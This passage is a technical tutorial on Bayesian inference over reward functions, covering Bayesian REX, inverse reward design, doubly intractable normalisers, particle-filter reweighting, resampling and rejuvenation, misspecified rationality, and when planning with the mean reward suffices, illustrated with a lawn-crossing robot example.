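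A neural network that computes rewards from a game screen may have millions of parameters, and a random walk over all of them would be very slow. Brown and colleagues first train the network on auxiliary tasks that require no reward labels. They then freeze everything except the last layer, so the reward is a linear function of learned features, r_θ(s) = θ · φ(s). The agent sums the features over each demonstration once, and can then compute that demonstration's return under any proposed θ with a single dot product.

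With this method, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop, about 3 milliseconds each. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier version of the work, notes that solving one decision problem of this complexity may take hours or days. At one hour per proposal, 100,000 samples would take more than 11 years.

Brown and colleagues drew 200,000 reward samples for each of five Atari games, using ranked demonstrations but not the game score. In three of the games, the resulting policies did better than those of T-REX, which learns from the same kind of rankings but returns only one reward function. This is weak evidence that a posterior leads to better play. A stronger reason to use the samples is that they provide a measure of uncertainty, which a single reward function cannot.

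These samples capture uncertainty only about the last layer's weights. If the frozen features do not distinguish two kinds of screen, every sample gives both the same reward, so the samples cannot reflect uncertainty about whether the rewards differ. Ensembles of separately trained reward networks also let the features vary, but they usually have few members.

### Inverse reward design: a hand-written reward as evidence

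In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the evidence from the designer. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, but she doesn't think of lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward function as written, it may drive straight through.

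Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward, written θ̃ here, as an observation about the true reward θ. She was more likely to write θ̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by θ:

P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(β θ · μ(θ̃)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ · μ(θ′)) dθ′

Here μ(θ̃) is the feature expectations that result when the robot optimises θ̃ in the training environment. The integral runs over all reward functions θ′ that Alice could have written.

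Suppose one feature counts steps on lava. The training environment has no lava, so this count is zero for every policy there. The lava entry of θ is multiplied by zero in the numerator and throughout Z(θ), so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the entries as independent, the posterior for the lava entry is the same as its prior. In most samples from the posterior, grass will be worse than dirt, but the reward for lava will vary widely.

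Z(θ) is the inner integral that makes this posterior doubly intractable. Unlike the normalizing constant Z in Bayes' rule, it changes with θ, so it does not cancel when the walk compares two rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the first, they sample a finite list of reward functions that Alice might have written, plan once for each, and replace the integral with the sum of exp(β θ · μ_i) over the list. Adding the candidate θ to the list helped, probably because the best behaviour under θ contributes one of the largest terms. In the second, they integrate over trajectories instead of reward functions, which amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations with the feature totals μ(θ̃) and then running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

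Knowing that lava is uncertain does not by itself keep the robot away from it. If the robot maximises the average sampled reward, good and bad values for lava can cancel and leave it indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the trajectory that does best under the worst sample. They compare two versions of this planner:

whole trajectory: maximise min_i Σ_t θ_i · φ(s_t)

step by step: maximise Σ_t min_i θ_i · φ(s_t)

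Suppose one sample gives lava −10 and ice 0, and another gives lava 0 and ice −10. A path over one cell of each scores −10 in the whole-trajectory version and −20 in the step-by-step version. The step-by-step planner was substantially more robust in preliminary tests, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the set of samples is limited. The step-by-step version works if each dangerous terrain is penalised by at least one sample, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that penalises all of them.

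Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward. If the designer shifts the features so that plan B has a value of zero under every sample, the robot picks plan A only if A is better under all of them. The designer must therefore choose a reference point. If the starting state is set to zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Setting the average features of the training run to zero worked best in the preliminary tests, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps.

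The main experiment used grid maps with 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass for training, and maps with 5 per cent lava for testing. It measured how often the robot entered lava, under four conditions:

- Lava has its own feature, but Alice's training map never shows it.
- Two sensors agree on every terrain during training. At test time, lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other.
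- No feature identifies lava. Each terrain type produces noisy observations with 50 numbers, and Alice fits her reward to those directly.
- The observations are the same, but Alice defines her reward on the output of a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target.

The robot that used posterior samples avoided lava far better than one that took the written reward literally, and did so reliably in the first two conditions. All methods had difficulty with the classifier, which can label a lava cell as the target before the robot evaluates it.

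The experiment is a proof of concept on small maps, and no human designer took part. In the first two conditions, the experimenters drew the written reward at random. The planner is cautious about everything unfamiliar, so the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. Because the minimum does not depend on the samples' weights, a single implausible sample can determine the plan, and adding samples can only make the robot more pessimistic. Optimising the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of the belief, is less sensitive to one extreme sample.

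### When the inner normaliser matters

A normaliser like Z(θ) appears whenever the human chooses one option from a set. It has two terms for a comparison and a few for a softmax over a few actions, so the agent can compute it exactly. It becomes intractable when the options form a continuum, such as all the paths along which a human could guide a robot arm. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey study this case, where Z(θ) is the integral of exp(βr_θ(ξ)) over all possible trajectories ξ.

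The agent can ignore Z(θ) only if Z(θ) is the same for every θ. For linear rewards with θ of length one, Hoegerman and Losey give the condition that the attainable feature totals form a sphere centred at zero. The argument requires only symmetry, so a solid ball with evenly spread trajectories would also work. Real features rarely have this symmetry. For instance, the height of a robot's hand above a table and the tilt of a cup are never negative.

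Their example of a robot learning how to hold a cup shows what goes wrong without Z(θ). The cup can be at any angle from horizontal to vertical, and the robot considers two reward functions. Under one, horizontal is best with a reward of −5, and every other angle is worse. Under the other, vertical is best with a reward of 0, and horizontal is worst with −1.57. The human demonstrates the horizontal angle. With β = 1 and equal prior probabilities, the exact calculation gives a belief of 0.95 in the reward that favours horizontal. Without Z(θ), that belief is only 0.03, because the best angle under this reward scores lower than the worst angle under the other.

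Ignoring the normaliser favours reward functions that assign high reward to everything, whether or not they explain the human's choice. Running the Markov chain for longer doesn't help, because the chain converges to the wrong distribution, and the convergence diagnostic R̂ will still look fine. More data can make the error worse, because with K demonstrations the missing factor is raised to the power K.

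The posterior formula in Ramachandran and Amir has the same flaw, although their normaliser is only a short sum. They treat the softmax denominators as part of a constant, but these depend on the reward. At γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward of every state raises all Q-values by 1 and leaves the expert's choices unchanged. After 50 observed actions with β = 1, the likelihood term in the formula is nevertheless e⁵⁰ times larger for the raised reward, and only the prior limits this bias toward larger rewards. Bajgar and colleagues keep the denominators in their likelihood.

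An agent that cannot ignore Z(θ) can estimate it by averaging exp(βr_θ(ξ)) over randomly sampled trajectories, or replace it with the largest value of that expression. Hoegerman and Losey show that the maximum becomes accurate as the human approaches perfect rationality, because the best trajectory then dominates the integral. Random samples are likely to miss that trajectory, which makes the average less accurate. When the human is noisier, many trajectories contribute to the integral, and the average is the better estimate.

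They also adapt a method from statistics, Double Metropolis-Hastings, that removes Z(θ) from the acceptance ratio. For each proposed θ′, a second random walk generates an artificial demonstration ξ′ of the kind a human with reward θ′ would give. With one real demonstration ξ, the ratio becomes

[p(θ′) P(ξ | θ′) P(ξ′ | θ)] / [p(θ) P(ξ | θ) P(ξ′ | θ′)]

Z(θ) and Z(θ′) now each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. The second walk must run long enough for ξ′ to be a fair draw. For K demonstrations, the exact version of the method needs K artificial ones. Hoegerman and Losey's pseudocode generates one and counts it K times. This still cancels the normalisers, but the first walk is no longer guaranteed to sample the right posterior.

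Their experiments nevertheless favour the method. In three simulated robot tasks with two features each, 100 simulated humans each gave three demonstrations. Double Metropolis-Hastings produced the smallest error in the estimated reward in every task, and ignoring the normaliser produced the largest. Ten people then corrected a real robot arm by hand to teach it rewards that the experimenters had assigned. When the model allowed each correction to depend on the one before, Double Metropolis-Hastings again gave the most accurate rewards and the best robot behaviour. In the cup example, it took 20 per cent longer than the sampled-average or maximum methods for the same number of steps.

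## How are the weights updated as new feedback arrives?

Feedback usually arrives one piece at a time. When a new piece d comes in, the agent multiplies each sample's weight by the likelihood of d and divides by the total:

w_i ← w_i p(d | θ_i) / Σ_j w_j p(d | θ_j)

Only the new feedback enters this calculation. If the answers are independent of each other for any given reward function, the agent gets the same weights whether it processes them one at a time, in any order, or all at once. With demonstrations, it can also reuse the action values it computed when it planned for each sample at the start, so another demonstration in the same environment requires no new planning.

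In the lawn example, one answer in favour of crossing moved the weights only a little. If the owner keeps giving the same answer, they develop as follows:

| Lawn penalty | Start | After 1 answer | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.370 | 0.687 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.307 | 0.271 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Effective sample size | 4 | 3.47 | 1.83 | 1.31 |

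The robot is right to shift towards low penalties. But after ten answers the penalty could still be 0.5 or 1.5, and only one sample in that region has much weight, so the robot can't represent the remaining uncertainty. This concentration of nearly all the weight on a few samples is called weight degeneracy.

Programmers do the update in logarithms, because a product of many likelihoods soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, and 1,100 answers with a probability of one half each are enough to get there. If every weight becomes zero, the agent can't normalise. It therefore stores ℓ_i, the logarithm of each weight before normalising, and adds log p(d | θ_i) for each new answer. To recover the weights, it subtracts the largest value m first:

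w_i = exp(ℓ_i − m) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j − m)

The factor exp(−m) cancels, and the largest term is now 1. After five answers, the four logarithms in the lawn example are −0.63, −1.57, −3.47 and −6.57 (leaving out the equal starting weights). Subtracting the largest gives 0, −0.93, −2.83 and −5.93, and the robot computes the weights in the table from these values.

*A sequential particle filter method for static models* (Chopin, 2002) shows that, with plenty of data, how much a new batch degrades the weights depends on its size relative to the data already used. Going from 100 to 200 answers degrades them about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The first few answers therefore degrade the weights most, particularly if the samples come from a flat prior. Chopin recommends starting from samples of the posterior given a small part of the data, which the agent could get from a short MCMC run.

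### Why a fixed reward is harder than a moving state

In robot localisation, the step that moves each particle forward also adds random noise to account for wheel slip, so two copies of the same particle soon separate. Reward samples skip this step because the model treats the person's reward function as fixed, so copies stay identical. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (2014) states that, with a fixed parameter, the algorithm explores the possible values only in its initial step. After that, the number of distinct reward functions can fall but not rise.

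Resampling alone doesn't prevent degeneracy, because it replaces unequal weights with unequal numbers of copies, which carry the same information less precisely. Chopin says that resampling saves computing time on samples with negligible weight but doesn't protect against degeneracy, and that it hides the problem because many copies of one sample look like a non-degenerate set.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) shows that when an agent only reweights and resamples, its average return can get worse with experience. The agent is uncertain about the structure of its environment, which is fixed in the same way as a reward function. In one test it must open one of two doors. It loses 100 points if it opens the door with a tiger behind it and gains 10 if it opens the one with gold. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point, but it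 doesn't know which of eight features of the world affect what it hears. The agent did well in most runs, but in some its belief settled on a structure that left out the tiger's position, and it then opened doors at random for an expected return of −45. Katt and colleagues' agent, which generates fresh samples by MCMC whenever the running likelihood of its belief drops below a threshold, did not deteriorate in this way.

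### Multinomial and systematic resampling

Resampling is still useful as preparation for a step that moves the copies apart. Imagine the weights laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that each sample owns a stretch as long as its weight. Multinomial resampling then works like this:

1. Draw N random points on the line, independently of each other.
2. For each point, copy the sample that owns the stretch where it falls.
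3. Give every copy the weight 1/N.

Systematic resampling needs only one random number:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1/N.
2. Take the evenly spaced points u, u + 1/N, u + 2/N and so on, up to N points.
3. Copy the owner of each point and give every copy the weight 1/N.

After five answers, the stretches in the lawn example end at 0.687, 0.958, 0.998 and 1. If u = 0.10, the points are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, so the robot keeps three copies of penalty 1 and one of penalty 2. Systematic resampling keeps at least one copy of penalty 2 whatever u is, while multinomial resampling has a 22 per cent chance of returning four copies of penalty 1.

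*Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* (2016) reports that systematic resampling takes time proportional to the number of samples, N. Multinomial resampling takes slightly longer if the program looks up each point separately. Both take negligible time compared with planning.

Systematic resampling, however, can add far more noise than multinomial resampling. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005) construct such a case in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, and prove that stratified resampling, which draws one independent point in each of N equal intervals, never adds more noise than multinomial resampling. Suppose 100 samples alternate between two reward functions, and one of these has three quarters of the total weight. The evenly spaced points land at the same positions in every pair of samples. Half the time the agent gets 50 copies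 of each reward function, and half the time it gets 100 copies of the heavier one and loses the other, which held a quarter of its belief. Adding more samples doesn't reduce this risk, but shuffling them before resampling does. Douc and colleagues think such cases are probably rare.

Each round of resampling loses some samples, so agents usually resample only when the benefit outweighs that loss. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), a method for learning cause-and-effect graphs from an expert's answers, resamples only when the effective sample size drops below a chosen fraction of the number of samples. With a threshold of one half, the lawn robot would resample after the fifth answer, because its effective sample size after the fourth is 2.04, still above the threshold.

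### Moving the copies apart

Chopin's algorithm repeatedly reweights, resamples and moves the samples. In the move, called rejuvenation, each resampled copy takes an MCMC step that targets the posterior given all feedback so far. This step leaves the posterior unchanged, so samples that already represent it need no burn-in. Duplicate copies only need to separate, and one step each may be enough for that.

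The obvious move is a small random step, but Chopin warns against judging it by how many proposals the sampler accepts. Tiny steps are nearly always accepted and turn identical copies into nearly identical ones, which is no real improvement and is harder to detect. He prefers to draw each proposal θ′ from a Gaussian g with the weighted mean and covariance of the current set, regardless of where the copy is now. The acceptance probability becomes

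min{1, [p(θ′ | D) g(θ)] / [p(θ | D) g(θ′)]}

A high acceptance rate now means that the set has fresh samples. Chopin tested this on a regression problem with five unknown coefficients and 1,000 observations. With 2,000 particles, a run took about a minute on a 500-megahertz computer, and ten runs gave almost the same estimates. The Gaussian is less suitable when the posterior has several separate peaks, as in the four-state world, because many proposals land between the peaks.

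Copies whose proposals are rejected stay identical, and Chopin merges them into one sample with their combined weight. If the lawn robot has three copies of penalty 1 and one of penalty 2, the formula gives an effective sample size of 4. After merging, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective sample size is 1.6, which better reflects that there are only two distinct penalties.

Even a small set of samples can search a large space if the moves are good. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that learns video games while holding only 20 candidate descriptions of the rules, including what earns points. A game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible descriptions. Every 20 steps of play, the agent resamples once and makes five rounds of moves, each changing a single rule. It makes 20 times as many updates when a new kind of object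 appears or when the agent dies, since its candidates are most likely to be wrong then.

MCMC moves take a lot of computation because the agent must reprocess all past feedback to compute p(θ′ | D). If the feedback includes demonstrations, the agent must also plan for each proposed reward function.

Jitter is a cheaper way to separate copies: the agent adds a little random noise to each. It needs no past feedback, which is why *Uniform convergence over time of a nested particle filtering scheme* (2016) uses it in place of MCMC moves. But noise that ignores the evidence makes the belief wider than it should be. If each round adds 1 per cent to the variance, a hundred rounds multiply it by 2.7 unless new feedback narrows it again. A common correction, which Liu and West proposed in 2001, pulls the samples towards their weighted mean θ̄ before adding the noise:

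θ_i′ = λθ_i + (1 − λ)θ̄ + noise, with noise variance (1 − λ²)V

Pulling the samples toward their mean reduces the set's variance, V, to λ²V, and the added noise restores the lost variance, so the mean and variance stay the same on average. *A Kalman particle filter for online parameter estimation* (2019) uses the same correction to preserve them. With λ = 0.995, each round moves the samples 0.5% of the way to the mean and adds noise with a standard deviation about a tenth of the set's.

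The correction preserves only the mean and the variance. If the belief has three peaks, repeated jitter draws them together and fills the gaps between them. In *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025), the Liu-West filter with 20,000 particles consistently overestimated the recovery rate in an epidemic model, probably because it pulls samples towards the mean. The filter was also tracking a changing epidemic, so the error may differ in size when rewards are fixed. The amount of noise is also hard to choose. *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models* (2013) notes that with too little noise, the samples may fail to follow a large change in the posterior.

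Tempering deals with feedback that is too informative to absorb in one step, such as a long demonstration. The agent brings in the likelihood gradually through a series of distributions

p_a(θ) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ)^a

and raises a from 0 to 1. After each increase it reweights, resamples and moves. It can choose every increase so that the effective sample size stays above, say, half of N. If the lawn robot received its five identical answers as one batch, raising a by 0.2 at a time would produce the same weights as taking the answers one by one. Chopin gets a similar effect by feeding in the data in portions, but a single very informative observation has no portions, whereas its likelihood can still be raised to a power. The agent must finish at a = 1, because stopping earlier discounts the evidence.

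Finally, the agent can discard the old samples and run a new Markov chain on all the feedback. This keeps errors from earlier updates from accumulating, and chains from scattered starting points may find explanations that the old samples had lost. Chopin objects that each new chain makes no use of the computation spent on the previous one.

The costs differ by orders of magnitude. For a set of 1,000 samples and 50 past answers or demonstrated actions, one update requires roughly the following:

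| Step | Likelihood terms | Planning problems if the feedback is demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 1,000 | 0 |
| Resampling | 0 | 0 |
| Jitter | 0 | 1,000 |
| One MCMC move per sample | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Tempering in five stages, one move each | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| A new chain of 100,000 steps | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |

Jitter requires planning because the agent needs action values for the new reward functions before it can judge the next demonstration. If one planning problem takes a second, a round of MCMC moves takes 17 minutes and a new chain takes 28 hours. Comparisons with fixed features require no planning, so a new chain takes only minutes, as in Bayesian REX. An agent that gets a few comparisons a day can rerun the chain after each one instead of using the other methods.

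### Half-spaces on a sphere

Some particle filters from research on teaching use linear rewards and fix the length of θ at one, so every possible reward function is a point on a sphere. Suppose a teacher who makes no errors prefers trajectory A to B. Let a be A's feature totals minus B's, rescaled to length one. The true reward must then lie in the half of the sphere where a · θ ≥ 0.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models a human student who watches a robot and tries to work out its reward function. If the robot takes a two-step detour around mud, the student should conclude that the reward function penalizes mud at least twice as much as a step. Each demonstration cuts away part of the sphere of possible reward weights, and the area that remains measures how much the student still has to learn. But people misunderstand and forget,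 so a student may later fail a test on the mud. That contradicts a cut the model has already made, and with exact cuts the model can't restore the area it removed.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, replace the exact cuts with a weighted set of samples and a softer rule. For each constraint, they multiply the weight of a sample by a density with two parts. It is uniform on the consistent side. On the other side it follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. Scaled so that the parts meet at the boundary, the multiplier is

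1 if a · θ ≥ 0, and exp(κ a · θ) if a · θ < 0

With κ set to 2, a belief directly opposite to *a* keeps 14 per cent of its weight relative to the consistent beliefs, whereas an exact cut would reduce its weight to zero.

The rule is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing an answer's multiplier by the sum of the multipliers for that answer and its opposite gives 1 / (1 + exp(−κ a · θ)), which is Bradley-Terry with β = κ. Without that division, the rule treats all beliefs consistent with the answer as equally good, including those that barely favour the right option.

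In Lee and colleagues' filter, the robot tracks a human student's belief about a reward function that the robot already knows. It updates the weights after every demonstration and test. When the effective sample size gets low, it uses systematic resampling and adds Gaussian noise to the copies. To avoid planning for each new sample, Lee and colleagues solved the decision problem in advance for 2,500 points on the sphere, and they use the solution for the point nearest the sample. This works with three features, but a sphere in ten dimensions would need far more points for the same spacing.

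If a test answer contradicts nearly every sample, the total weight before normalising becomes very small, and the robot adds new samples that fit the latest answer. This reset makes sense for a student, whose belief may have changed. An agent learning a fixed reward should be more careful with it, because the new samples ignore all earlier feedback and the surprising answer may have been a slip.

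In a study with 204 participants, people who received the full programme of demonstrations, tests and remedial lessons predicted the robot's behaviour with 43 per cent less regret than people who saw demonstrations chosen in advance. This supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because Lee and colleagues did not compare it with another model of the student inside the same programme. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses the same filter to prepare one fixed curriculum for all participants. In that paper, the filter represents the likely beliefs of learners as a group rather than those of a particular person.

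In Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), a robot learns the reward from a human teacher who knows it. Mirenzi and Admoni distinguish the robot's belief about the reward, the teacher's model of that belief, and the robot's estimate of the teacher's model. When someone else teaches the robot while the teacher is away, the robot's belief changes but the teacher's model does not.

The mathematical analysis eliminates every reward function that conflicts with an answer, while the simulated robot only lowers the weights of conflicting samples. The simulations use 2,500 samples for ten features, so if each answer eliminated half of them, only about one would be left after 11 answers. That would be too few answers, because a robot that chose its own questions needed about 16 to reach the target for agreement with the true reward.

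### When the model of the human is wrong

All these updates rely on the likelihood, and the rationality parameter β determines how strongly a single answer counts. Suppose the true lawn penalty is 1 and the owner behaves as the model predicts with β = 1. Crossing is better by 2, so the owner gives the wrong answer 12 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 5 expects such a mistake about once in 22,000 answers. After ten answers, the weight on the true penalty is:

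| Mistakes in ten answers | Robot assumes β = 1 | Robot assumes β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.516 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.000002 |

This owner has a one in three chance of making at least two mistakes in ten answers. If that happens, the robot concludes that the penalty is probably 3, at which the two routes are equally good and the owner is equally likely to give either answer. More answers don't lead the robot back to the true penalty of 1. Each correct answer doubles the weight of penalty 1 relative to penalty 3, but each mistake divides that ratio by 11,000, and this owner makes a mistake about once in every eight answers. In the long run the robot settles on penalty 2, at which crossing is still the better route, but by only half the true margin.

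Resampling makes the loss permanent, because a sample with a weight of two in a million will almost certainly get no copies, and reweighting can't restore a reward function that is no longer in the set. Nor can reweighting add one that was never there. If the true penalty were 6, the owner's answers would push nearly all the weight onto penalty 4, the closest candidate, and the robot would become more and more certain of a wrong value. MCMC moves could reach 6, but they wouldn't correct for a wrong β, because they follow the posterior which that β implies. With β = 5 and a continuous range of penalties, the samples would gather around 2.6 instead of 1.

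If β is too low, a single mistake does little damage and the sample set keeps its variety for longer, but if comparisons are the only feedback, the robot eventually overestimates how strongly the owner feels.

The likelihood can also be wrong in ways that changing β cannot fix. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) considers a robot that assumes the person is only trying to earn reward, when the person may be choosing actions to teach the robot what the reward is.

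One remedy is to treat the model of the human as uncertain. When several people give feedback, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses the β of whichever teacher answered in the update. If β is unknown, the agent can average over several values. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) recommends this for teaching strategies in general, with the robot averaging the likelihood of each human action over its belief about the strategy. Suppose the lawn robot gives β = 1 and β = 5 equal probability for every answer. A mistake then has a likelihood of 0.06 under the true penalty, compared with 0.00005 for β = 5 alone. After two mistakes in ten answers, the true penalty keeps a weight of 0.24. The robot could also store a value of β with each reward sample and learn both from the answers, but the same number of samples would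 then have to cover an extra dimension.

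## When is the average reward enough, and when does the agent need the whole set?

If an agent's only goal is to maximize its average return and it will receive no more feedback, it can average its reward samples into a single reward function, plan for that one, and discard the samples.

To see why, write r_i for the reward function of sample i, r̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i for the mean reward, and V_π(r) for the value of policy π under reward r. For a fixed policy,

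Σ_i w_i V_π(r_i) = Σ_i w_i E_π[Σ_t γ^t r_i(s_t, a_t)]
= E_π[Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i r_i(s_t, a_t)] = V_π(r̄)

The second line changes the order of the sums, which is valid because the probability of a trajectory depends on the policy and the environment, but not on which reward function is right. The equality holds for every fixed policy, so the best policy for r̄ also has the highest average value, and the agent solves one planning problem instead of N. If the rewards are not linear in θ, the agent must average the rewards, not the parameters.

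Ramachandran and Amir prove this result and conclude from it that the policy that maximises average value also minimises the average shortfall from optimal, because the optimal value under each reward function doesn't depend on what the agent does.

An agent can also learn the mean reward directly, without first forming a belief over reward functions. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. If the training loss is squared error, the network's best prediction is the mean reward given the behaviour, which is all a risk-neutral agent needs. They prove that the method is Bayes-optimal with unlimited data, provided the behaviour seen in use comes from the same distribution as in training.

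### Probabilities that act as weights

Suppose R₁ and R₂ are equally likely to be the right reward function, and the agent must choose one of three actions:

| Action | Return under R₁ | Return under R₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

C has the highest average reward, 4. An agent that knew the right reward function would choose A or B accordingly and always get 10. Full knowledge could therefore add at most 6 to the average reward.

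The same gap is C's average shortfall, which *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls Bayesian regret. The paper uses the mean-reward identity to show that the best policy for the mean reward has the lowest Bayesian regret. If that regret is zero, the policy is optimal under every reward function the agent considers possible, so learning which one is right would not help in that environment.

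C is not the best action under R₁ or R₂, and a person with either reward function would rarely choose it. So the mean reward can be a poor guess at what the person wants and still be the correct reward to plan with.

An agent that is certain the right reward is ½R₁ + ½R₂ would also choose C. It believes that the person cares about both things, half as much each, whereas the first agent believes that the person cares about one of them and doesn't know which. As long as neither agent will learn more, they act alike, and the probabilities work as weights in a compromise. Many other beliefs have the same average:

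| Belief | Best average | Average of the best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of ½R₁ + ½R₂ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Even odds on R₁ and R₂ | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Even odds on 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁ | 4 | 20 | 16 |

An agent that keeps only the mean can't tell these beliefs apart, so it can't determine whether the person's answer would be worth 0, 6 or 16.

### Risk, later feedback and questions

The identity fails in three cases: when the agent is risk-averse, when feedback is still to come, and when the agent's actions affect what it learns.

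Risk is the first reason an agent may need the whole set. An action D that returns 20 under R₁ and −10 under R₂ has an average return of 5, compared with 4 for C, so a risk-neutral agent prefers D. A cautious agent may not, but it can't tell from the averages that D could lose 10. To compute any measure of bad outcomes, such as the conditional value at risk, the agent needs the return under each sample.

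Risk can also enter through how the agent combines losses across states. Ramachandran and Amir state their result for every norm of the list of shortfalls, but their argument works only for the sum. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards and two possible starting states, and the agent chooses between A and B in each state. In the first state, A falls short by 1 under R₁ and B falls short by 1.2 under R₂. In the second state, the two rewards swap roles. The mean reward favours A in both states, so following it gives a largest shortfall of 1 under either reward. Choosing A in the first state and B in the second gives shortfalls of 1 and 1.2 under R₁, but none under R₂. The largest shortfall then averages 0.6 instead of 1, so an agent that wants to minimise its expected largest shortfall should not follow the mean.

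If the agent will receive more feedback, its later actions depend on what the person says, which depends on the right reward function. The trajectory probabilities then differ between samples, so the order of the sums can no longer be changed. In the three-action example, suppose the owner will reveal the right reward one step from now. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting on the mean now is worth 4.

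If the owner answers only when asked, and asking reduces the reward by 1, then asking is worth 8. An agent that plans with the mean reward would value it at only 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and would never ask.

A question is valuable because the agent can choose after hearing the answer. A Bayesian agent can't use the question to push its belief in a direction it likes, because its expected returns after the answer average to its current ones. In this example, the mean returns of A, B and C will become either (10, −10, 4) or (−10, 10, 4), which average to the current (0, 0, 4). If an agent's learning rule lacks this property, the agent may have a reason to steer the feedback towards rewards that are easy to earn.

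### Evaluating a policy under every sample

An agent that keeps the whole set must evaluate each policy under each sample. This takes little computation when rewards are linear in the features, because the feature expectations μ(π) don't depend on the reward parameters θ. The agent computes μ(π) once per policy, and the return under sample i is θ_i · μ(π).

For the lawn robot from the earlier sections, let the two features be units of time saved and number of lawn crossings. Crossing the lawn has μ = (3, 1) and going around has μ = (0, 0). The four samples are (1, −1), (1, −2), (1, −3) and (1, −4), and their dot products with (3, 1) are +2, +1, 0 and −1, as before.

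*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses this calculation to balance average return against risk. It starts from a more general version, in which the agent stores u(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. The return under any reward function, with or without features, is then Σ u(s, a) r(s, a). In an environment with 1,000 states and four actions, u has 4,000 entries, whereas μ has only ten entries if there are ten features.

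With 50 candidate policies and 1,000 reward samples, the agent evaluates 50 policies instead of 50,000 policy-sample pairs. It then computes 50,000 dot products, which take half a million multiplications with ten features. It can use the resulting table to find the highest average reward among the 50 policies. It can also average the highest reward under each sample, but this average will be too low if some samples' optimal policies are not among the 50. Finding those policies still requires planning.

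If the agent estimates μ from trial runs, an error of δ changes the estimated return under sample i by θ_i · δ. When the absolute values of the entries of θ_i sum to one, the size of this change is at most the largest absolute error in any single feature.

### A common scale and zero point

An average over samples makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same thing in every sample. Preferences alone don't provide a common unit. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that a utility function U encodes the same preferences as aU + b, for any positive a and any b.

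In the three-action example, tripling R₂ doesn't change what an agent does if it knows R₂ is right, because B is still best, followed by C and then A. But for the uncertain agent, the average rewards become −10 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, so it switches from C to B even though each candidate reward function still ranks the actions in the same order.

Boutilier pointed out in 2003 that decisions based on an average over utility functions are sensitive in this way. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes the same problem with pooling people's ratings of computer-generated text, where giving all raters the same numerical scale doesn't make their units equal.

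If the rationality parameter β is fixed, the likelihood can be used to put the candidate reward functions in a common unit, because larger rewards then imply more consistent choices. This is appropriate only if β would be the same whichever candidate is right.

Another option is to normalise each sample. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales non-negative utility weights so that they either sum to one or form a vector of length one, and treats the two versions as the same preference. For a single utility function they are. For an average, however, the choice can matter. Suppose one sample cares only about the first of two features, while an equally likely one cares about both equally:

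| Normalisation | First sample | Second sample | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries sum to one | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Length one | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.85, 0.35) |

If plan P collects 1 unit of the first feature and plan Q collects 2.7 units of the second, P scores higher under the first normalisation (0.75 to 0.68), but Q scores higher under the second (0.95 to 0.85).

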